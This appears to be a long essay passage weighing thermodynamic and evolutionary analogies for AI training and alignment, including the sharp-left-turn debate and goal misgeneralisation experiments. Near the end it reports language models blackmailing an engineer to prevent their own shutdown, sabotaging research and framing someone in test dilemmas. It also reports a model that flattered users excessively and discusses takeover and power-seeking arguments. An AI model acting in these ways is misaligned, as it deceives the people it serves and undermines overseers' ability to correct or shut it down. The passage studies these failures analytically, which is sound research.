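*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the valley calculation to language models. It treats the loss landscape as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Training moves the model slowly along the river while noise bounces it between the valley's sides. If the learning rate falls at the end of training, the bouncing dies down, and the final loss should depend linearly on the final learning rate.

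They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with various final learning rates. For the larger ones, the loss was close to

3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate)

so halving the final learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 lowered the loss by 0.033. Below about 0.00005 the loss rose again, because the learning rate had fallen too fast for the noise to settle. From the slope they estimated that only 4% of the model's directions are steep, but that number depends on a simplified version of the training program.

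They also looked for an "entropic force", a push from noise towards wider parts of the valley. Models trained with different learning rates but the same total movement reached nearly the same loss, so the force was close to zero, at least early in training.

The straight line is a success for the calculation, but the thermodynamic names attached to it add less. The paper's counterpart to the first law splits the loss into a slow part and a fast part, but under the physical law, energy is conserved, and loss isn't. The learning rate also sets both how noisy training is and how fast it moves, whereas heating a gas doesn't make time pass faster. Liu and colleagues say that this double role complicates the comparison, and that they ignored momentum and weight decay, which most training uses in practice.

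An even closer match, with the physics of an ideal gas, comes from Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described…*. They studied networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant doesn't change the output. In such a network, noise makes the list of parameters longer, in the sense of a vector's length, and weight decay makes it shorter. If weight decay is the pressure p, half the squared length is the volume V, and the noise sets the temperature T, then where the two effects balance

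pV = RT

which is the law for an ideal gas. R is about half the number of parameters. With uniform noise the match is exact.

In an image classifier with 43,692 parameters, the researchers tested a predicted relation between the learning rate, weight decay and the network's entropy. It held to within about 3% after they smoothed noisy estimates. But the predicted value also follows from the formula for the length, provided the rest of the entropy depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay. The result therefore supports their equations of training more than it supports thermodynamics as an extra source of predictions. They could run only two of their four tests on real networks, because uneven noise replaces the loss with a function nobody can write down.

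An ideal gas obeys its law because its particles don't interact. A network's parameters interact strongly, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the law in networks to the fact that rescaling the parameters doesn't change the network's output. Since the same equation holds for a different reason, properties of gases that depend on particles not interacting don't carry over to networks.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, found a use for entropic forces in choosing between solutions that are equally good. Taking finite, noisy steps is approximately like moving smoothly downhill on the loss plus

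(η/4) × (average squared gradient)

The two-parameter network from the discussion of grokking multiplies its input by a × b, so every pair with a product of 1 does equally well. When the data are noisy, the squared gradient is proportional to a² + b², which is 100.01 for the pair 10 and 0.1 but only 2 when both are 1. The noise therefore slowly pushes the network towards equal values. In larger networks of a common type, trained without weight decay, the same force evens out the gradients across layers, an effect that has been compared to equipartition.

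They prove from this that two networks that only multiply and add, trained on differently transformed versions of the same data, end up with matching internal representations, apart from rotation and scale. The proof assumes no weight decay, and they show that the match disappears when weight decay is the only influence. The representations of two vision models, with 86 and 300 million parameters, partly matched, but this might also be because both were trained on the same images. What they call entropy falls during training, whereas the entropy of an isolated physical system can't fall, but the theorem doesn't depend on what the quantity is called.

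### Friston's free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed the free energy principle, which would cover brains, organisms and machines. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) presents it as a claim about any self-organising system that can be separated statistically from its surroundings and that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium. According to the principle, such a system can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy, and so as inferring the hidden causes of what it senses.

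Write w for a hidden state of the world, x for an observation and q(w) for the system's belief. Variational free energy is the average, according to that belief, of

ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(x given w)

Suppose the chance of rain is 20%, and the street has a 90% chance of getting wet if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If someone sees a wet street and still gives rain a 20% chance, the free energy of that belief is 1.86. Raising the probability of rain to 69%, as Bayes' theorem requires, lowers the free energy to its minimum, 1.35.

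The calculation contains no temperature or joules. Physical free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and it measures how much work a system can do. The two formulas have the same form, but that doesn't make a belief about rain a store of energy. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, which Friston co-wrote, likewise describes the principle's free energy and entropy as "of a fundamentally different sort" from those of thermodynamics.

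Defenders answer that variational and thermodynamic free energy are still connected. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston argues that variational free energy is a property of a single system and thermodynamic free energy of a collection of systems, but that in a steady state a system's variational free energy is related to its thermodynamic potential.

In thermal equilibrium, the probability p of a state is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so −ln p gives the state's energy E in units of kT, up to a constant. Living things are not in equilibrium, so this relation need not hold for them. One can still define a potential as −ln p, as Chaudhari and Soatto did for the parameters of a network, but that potential can't be measured in joules. To show a physical link, researchers would have to measure how a system's beliefs relate to its heat or work.

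The free energy principle also has mathematical problems. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) gave a counterexample to the principle's original central lemma and showed that key steps need unstated assumptions, though they say this doesn't conclusively rule out the general idea. Researchers have built learning algorithms on the principle, and can judge those algorithms by how well they work. But the principle covers so many systems, most of them not intelligent, that we can't use it alone to predict how an AI will behave.

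### A force towards open futures

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposes a physical connection between intelligence and entropy. Ordinary entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in now, whereas the paper uses a measure of how varied the system's possible paths are over some future period. It then defines a force that pushes the system towards more varied futures.

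In a simple example, a counter sits on a row of five squares with a wall at each end. Each turn, it can stay put or move one square left or right, unless a wall blocks it. Over two turns it has 5 possible paths from an end square, 8 from the square beside it and 9 from the middle. A force towards squares with more possible paths would push the counter to the middle.

In their simulations, such a force pushed a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. One disc used a second, smaller disc to knock a third out of a tube, and two discs pulled together on a string to bring an object within reach. Nobody had programmed these goals. The paper suggests a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior".

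The simulations show how objects would behave under this force, but the paper doesn't derive the force from the known laws of motion. The researchers imposed it, as the science writer Philip Ball (2013) observed. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that the physics was made up. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) replied that physicists often explore invented laws to learn what is possible, but he thought the claims in a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company were greatly overstated.

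The derivation may also have a gap. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out that the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, every starting point gives the same total, so the force is zero. The example with the squares avoids this because the wall removes moves, but the walls in the simulations only bounced the particle back. Kappen allows that hidden variables might still produce a force in the two disc puzzles, though not for the particle or the pole.

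Wissner-Gross and Freer better explain why anything would follow such a force. An organism that keeps its options open may survive changes it didn't expect, so natural selection could produce organisms that estimate the force by simulating possible futures. But an organism that can simulate its futures already has much of the intelligence the theory was meant to explain, and that intelligence would have come from selection rather than thermodynamics.

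Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an interview with Wissner-Gross, uses the idea to explain how a superintelligence might take over the world. One part of this does apply to AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep its own options open and to reduce those of its competitors. This follows from planning towards a goal and does not depend on thermodynamics.

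### From driven matter to accelerationism

The physicist Jeremy England started from established physics. In 2013 England derived a minimum for the heat q that something must release when it copies itself. If copies appear at a rate g and fall apart at a rate δ, then

q/kT + (change in internal entropy) ≥ ln(g/δ)

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and takes about four years, or 35,000 hours, to fall apart. Since ln 35,000 is 10.5, each copy has to release roughly 10 kT of heat if its internal entropy hardly changes. England later argued for "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter driven by an outside energy source can drift into arrangements that absorb and release that energy unusually well, because such changes are hard to undo.

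Effective accelerationism, a movement that argues for faster technological growth, took up these ideas in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its members claim that the universe favours arrangements that capture and use more energy, and that intelligent civilisations do this best. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up AI.

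England's inequality sets a minimum amount of heat that a molecule must release to copy itself. Releasing more heat would not in itself make the molecule copy faster, so the inequality doesn't establish the first of these claims. Dissipative adaptation comes closer, but it describes only what can happen under suitable conditions. In 2021 England and colleagues reported experiments in which small flapping robots settled into the arrangements that their own motion disturbed least, which is a different tendency from releasing as much energy as possible.

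The step from dissipation to intelligence is even weaker. Wildfires and hurricanes release a great deal of energy without intelligence. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and gives nearly all of it back as heat, and it would do much the same without humans, who use about 20 terawatts. Better chips also release less heat per operation, so a tendency toward greater dissipation would favor worse chips. Even if intelligence did tend to arise, the physics would not settle disputes about the pace of AI, because it does not establish whether that takes ten years or a billion.

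We also can't infer what people should do from a tendency in nature. The second law ensures that bodies decay, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop treating patients. If physics made faster AI development inevitable, nobody would need to campaign for it. If people can slow it down, then physics permits both faster and slower development.

The accelerationists' best arguments are about economics, competition and politics rather than thermodynamics. Societies with more energy and knowledge can support more people and repair more damage. Societies that refuse to grow may lose out to others, and their values may disappear. Many competing developers may also find good uses for AI that a central authority would have missed or forbidden. Some of these claims may be right. But developers can also gain a competitive advantage by doing things nobody wants, such as skipping safety tests to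 release a model first. How often that happens depends on how companies and governments behave, and thermodynamics has no bearing on it.

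## What does biological evolution show about the goals of trained AI systems?

Accelerationists look to nature for a goal that people should adopt, but other writers treat evolution as a warning about the goals that AI systems may acquire. Natural selection favoured people who passed on many copies of their genes, yet few people today try to pass on as many as they can, and many use contraception. By analogy, a developer might train an AI system for one goal and end up with a system that pursues another.

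### The argument in its holders' terms

Inclusive genetic fitness, the biological measure in this argument, counts the gene copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky observed that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could lead to a child. Desire was a good enough substitute for fitness as long as sex usually led to children.

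Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) turned this into an argument about machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training program is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, for instance one that compares plans, the network's objective may differ from the training program's. The human brain is their example of an optimiser that natural selection produced.

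Training can produce different objectives because it scores only a network's behavior. Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward in every maze, so the rewards don't determine which goal the agent learns. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, only the goal "reach doors" would lead the agent to the door.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a network might do better in training by pursuing a substitute for the intended goal. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. A network with limited computing power might score higher by pursuing something simple that usually accompanies the intended goal. They describe evolution as only an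 "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such mismatches can exist, and their argument about training does not depend on the analogy.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on evolution more heavily. His *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities start to work in situations far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over. He argues that many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers prefer. His main example is humans, who did not start pursuing genetic fitness once they could reason about it, and instead invented condoms. Their abilities also jumped far beyond those of other animals, for example in how fast and high they can fly.

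Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AI development to end in a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences" (quoted in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*). This claim is much stronger than the claim that a mismatch can happen, and the sharp left turn adds a claim about timing.

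### Pope's objections

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the analogy compares the wrong things. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) points out that natural selection acted on genes, not directly on anyone's values. Genes set up the brain's learning process and determine what feels rewarding, and each person then acquires values from experience. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) matches the parts of the analogy as follows.

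| Role | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores the results of learning | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies them to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network's units |

Natural selection changes the top row, but training an AI changes the middle one, so Pope considers a person's learning over a lifetime the closest human counterpart to AI training.

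People alive today learned their values in the modern world, from different experiences than their ancestors had. The contraception argument instead treats them as a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and fails in the modern one. Pope expects behavior to differ more between two systems that learned from different data than within one system that meets new situations, so the human case makes AI look less stable than it is.

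Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. Sugar and fat activate reward circuits, so people who eat ice cream learn to seek it out. He concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but concedes that this is hard when the reward comes from another trained model whose details nobody knows. The book holds that such tastes would have been very hard to predict, while Falk Lieder, commenting on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks they were predictable.

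Pope also argues that natural selection had no chance to make people value fitness itself. In a standard model from genetics, the change in a trait's average over one generation is

(heritable variation in the trait) × (strength of selection on it)

No ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could value it more than anyone else did. Without that variation, even strong selection could not favour people who valued fitness. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argued that genes would have had to build in a model of DNA, because early humans could not have learned about it from their senses. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about human values before its developers begin to shape its behaviour.

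Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the sudden growth of human abilities by culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Most animals' learning dies with them, but humans pass some of theirs on. Even if only a ten-thousandth survives, Pope estimates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. (This counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is only a guess.)

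Pope says that to repeat this, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process with no human goals in its objective, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research, but that is a different mechanism. He expects developers to be able to experiment with it along the way.

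Pope doesn't conclude that learners adopt whatever goal their rewards suggest. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed a relative, so human learning doesn't produce people who pursue reward above all. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about AI goals and human evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning itself.

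### Replies, and rival lessons from the same history

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism behind a past case seldom applies directly to AI. But Bartha's test also requires checking the mechanism. If something essential to the human jump is known to be missing from AI development, that is a critical difference, and the jump is no longer evidence. A better reply is that Pope's explanation may be incomplete. Chimpanzees learn to use tools from one another, and some whales learn songs, so culture alone doesn't explain why only humans built aircraft. Perhaps some change in the brain allowed culture to accumulate, and a similar change could occur in an AI.

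Soares anticipated the objection that no developer supervised evolution. He accepts that humans can foresee problems and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had, but he doesn't think current proposals are good enough. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. An AI that learns for months on its own is more like Pope's unsupervised learner than a chatbot is.

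Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the two processes differ, but they conclude that AI training is less likely than evolution to produce kindness. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, says that love and friendship evolved under particular conditions, in hunter-gatherer groups whose members cooperated, competed and had children together. AI training has no such conditions. This reply overlooks that a language model can also pick up kind behaviour from human writing, though whether it would keep behaving that way as it became much more capable is part of the dispute.

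Others see human history as encouraging for AI alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that human intelligence enormously increased fitness, so the result was a success by that measure. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* holds that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and was not its target. If the targets were desires for things like food, sex and company, people have kept those desires remarkably well.

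The world's population of over eight billion supports the optimists, but more than half of all countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations from eventually shrinking without immigration. More fundamentally, the answer depends on what one treats as evolution's equivalent of the developer's goal. Humans are a success if it is the number of descendants so far but a failure if it is wanting descendants above all else, and nature had no intention that could settle which is right.

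*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* may offer a closer comparison than natural selection, partly because AI developers, like breeders, have a purpose in mind. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness, and within about forty years most of his foxes sought human company. Breeders can therefore get roughly the temperament they select for. But breeders and AI developers both judge by behaviour, and a capable AI might behave well just to pass the test, which a fox can't do.

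### Which conclusions survive?

Applying the four questions to the evolution argument gives a different result for each of its conclusions. The table covers the first three.

| Conclusion about AI | What produced the feature in humans | Is it present in AI training? | Critical difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system's goal can differ from its training goal | Selection acted on results, not motives | Yes, the training program scores outputs | None known |
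| The goal will be alien to us | Nobody could value fitness, and nobody corrected the outcome | Only in part | Models learn about human values, and developers test and retrain them |
| Abilities will suddenly outrun good behaviour | Probably culture, which began to preserve what brains had learned | Not in that form | Developers already build on earlier results, and no known store of lost learning is waiting for release |

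Human evolution fully supports only the first conclusion, which is only a claim about what is possible. The differences in the other rows make evolution poor evidence either way about whether AI goals will be benign or progress will be gradual. People who make the stronger claims need other arguments, such as Soares's about accurate thinking.

Researchers also need to know what they would observe if the analogy failed. Soares says that a language model that answers moral questions well wouldn't reassure him, because he expects systems to do well on such measures before the sharp left turn. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He also concedes that people who doubt his view will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, which he calls an inconvenient property of his model. Good results so far can therefore count only weakly against his prediction,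 though this doesn't make it false. Pope's view is easier to test, because he expects alignment methods to keep working as models improve, and each new generation of models could show otherwise.

One commenter on Soares's post adds that any solution to the problem will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution. A developer therefore can't use the human case to determine which proposals would fail.

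### When evolutionary search follows the gradient

Evolution works by trial and error, whereas a training program calculates which way to move every parameter. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that this difference, which leads some people to reject the analogy, can matter less than it seems. They study a simple evolutionary search on one network. At each step, a program changes all the parameters slightly at random and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection, and otherwise undoes it.

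A simplified case with one parameter shows why this resembles ordinary training. Suppose the loss rises with slope g as the parameter increases, and each mutation is equally likely to be +σ or −σ. The program always keeps −σ, and for small mutations it keeps +σ with a probability of about 1 − βgσ. The average movement is then

½(−σ) + ½σ(1 − βgσ) = −(βσ²/2)g

which is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Whitelam and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a network of any design, with mutations drawn from a bell curve, in the limit of very small mutations.

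Any single run is much noisier than the average over many runs. If βgσ is 0.01, the average downhill movement per step is 0.005σ, but the random movement is about σ. Random movements partly cancel while downhill ones add up, so the total downhill movement equals the typical total random movement after about 40,000 steps.

In one test, the researchers trained a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a wave, keeping only mutations that didn't raise the loss. This corresponds to a version of gradient descent in which the step size doesn't depend on the slope. They averaged the parameters over 100 runs and got essentially the same network as gradient descent produced. With large enough mutations, the two networks no longer matched.

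So trial and error alone is not a critical difference. If both methods start from the same network, use the same loss and take small enough steps, they should reach the same parameters on average. Whitelam and colleagues note that the resulting networks would then also perform similarly on new examples.

But the result doesn't answer Pope's main objection, because both methods in the proof change the network's own parameters, the middle row of his table, whereas natural selection changes the genes that set up a learner. The proof also assumes a single network with a fixed loss, so it doesn't cover populations that exchange genes or the way an organism's fitness in nature depends on what other organisms do. The average can also mislead. If some runs produced a network that seeks doors and others one that seeks red things, a network with the average of their parameters might do neither. Finally,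 the proof doesn't show which goals either method produces.

### Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems will themselves be under natural selection, and that competition will favour selfish ones, meaning systems that spread at people's expense. Natural selection occurs wherever there is variation, inheritance, and a difference in success that depends on the inherited traits. If AI systems meet these conditions, natural selection applies to them directly, not by analogy with animals.

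AI models meet the conditions for natural selection to some extent. Companies offer many different models. Developers reuse designs, code and data from one model to the next, and often train new models on the outputs of older ones. Models that attract more users run in more copies and bring in more money for developing successors. Suppose one type of model starts with 1% of all copies and, in each round, multiplies 1.2 times as fast as its rivals. It will account for about half of the copies after 25 rounds and about 99% after 50.

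This arithmetic shows that traits which help a model spread will become more common, but not what those traits are. If users reward flattery, for example, flattery will spread. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company attributed this partly to training on user ratings and withdrew the version within days. The episode shows a pressure towards a trait nobody had intended, but also a developer intervening, which does not happen in the natural selection of finches.

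*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, explains that people expect the worst from natural selection because it is ruthlessly competitive and favors cooperation only under particular conditions. Aliens that evolved might therefore share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. The paper also reports that optimists think the comparison with AI fails on this point.

Selection by people can favour very different traits from selection in the wild, as the optimists rightly argue. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, a trait that would be dangerous around wolves. AI companies also deliberately redesign each model, and those changes probably matter more than differences in how fast existing models spread. But buyers select for what they notice, so a hidden fault can spread along with a useful ability. The argument that AI will become selfish would be much stronger if systems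 could copy themselves and obtain computing power without anyone's consent, because then nobody would be choosing which ones continue.

### What experiments show about trained goals

Researchers can also test directly whether AI systems learn the goals their developers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. The problem became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. The researchers called this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. It is the red-door problem in practice, so the claim that a system's goal can differ from the training goal no longer depends on evidence from evolution.

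In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, language models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models did this and tried several remedies.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training was mostly conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They think it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

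They then trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
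| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but did not make the model behave better on separate audits.

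The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

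These results partly support both sides. Training on correct actions alone did little, as people who distrust behavioural training would expect. But the remedies that worked best used explanations and stories, which have no counterpart in natural selection. Genes have no means of conveying to a brain why it should care about fitness, and no ancestral human could have understood the explanation. The critical difference that Pope identified therefore has practical effects in current language models.

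Li, Wichers and colleagues tested the same difference in another way in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They first trained models on documents discussing a written description of how the model should behave, then trained them to behave well. Two models that received identical training in behaviour ended up with different values, depending on which description their documents had discussed. This confirms Hubinger and colleagues' point that examples of behaviour can fit more than one goal, and shows that developers can influence which goal a model adopts.

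The evidence still comes from a limited set of behavioural tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover, and that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. They also found that models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

For present systems, the evolution analogy adds almost nothing to these experiments, which address the same question in AI systems directly and can be repeated with one thing changed. The analogy still matters mainly for systems far more capable than any tested so far. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods change with scale. They could get some by repeating the advice experiment on successively larger models to see whether the benefit shrinks. Even a steady benefit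 wouldn't refute Soares, who expects the failure only after abilities pass a threshold. But he would need evidence from AI to show that such a threshold is probable, because human evolution doesn't provide it.
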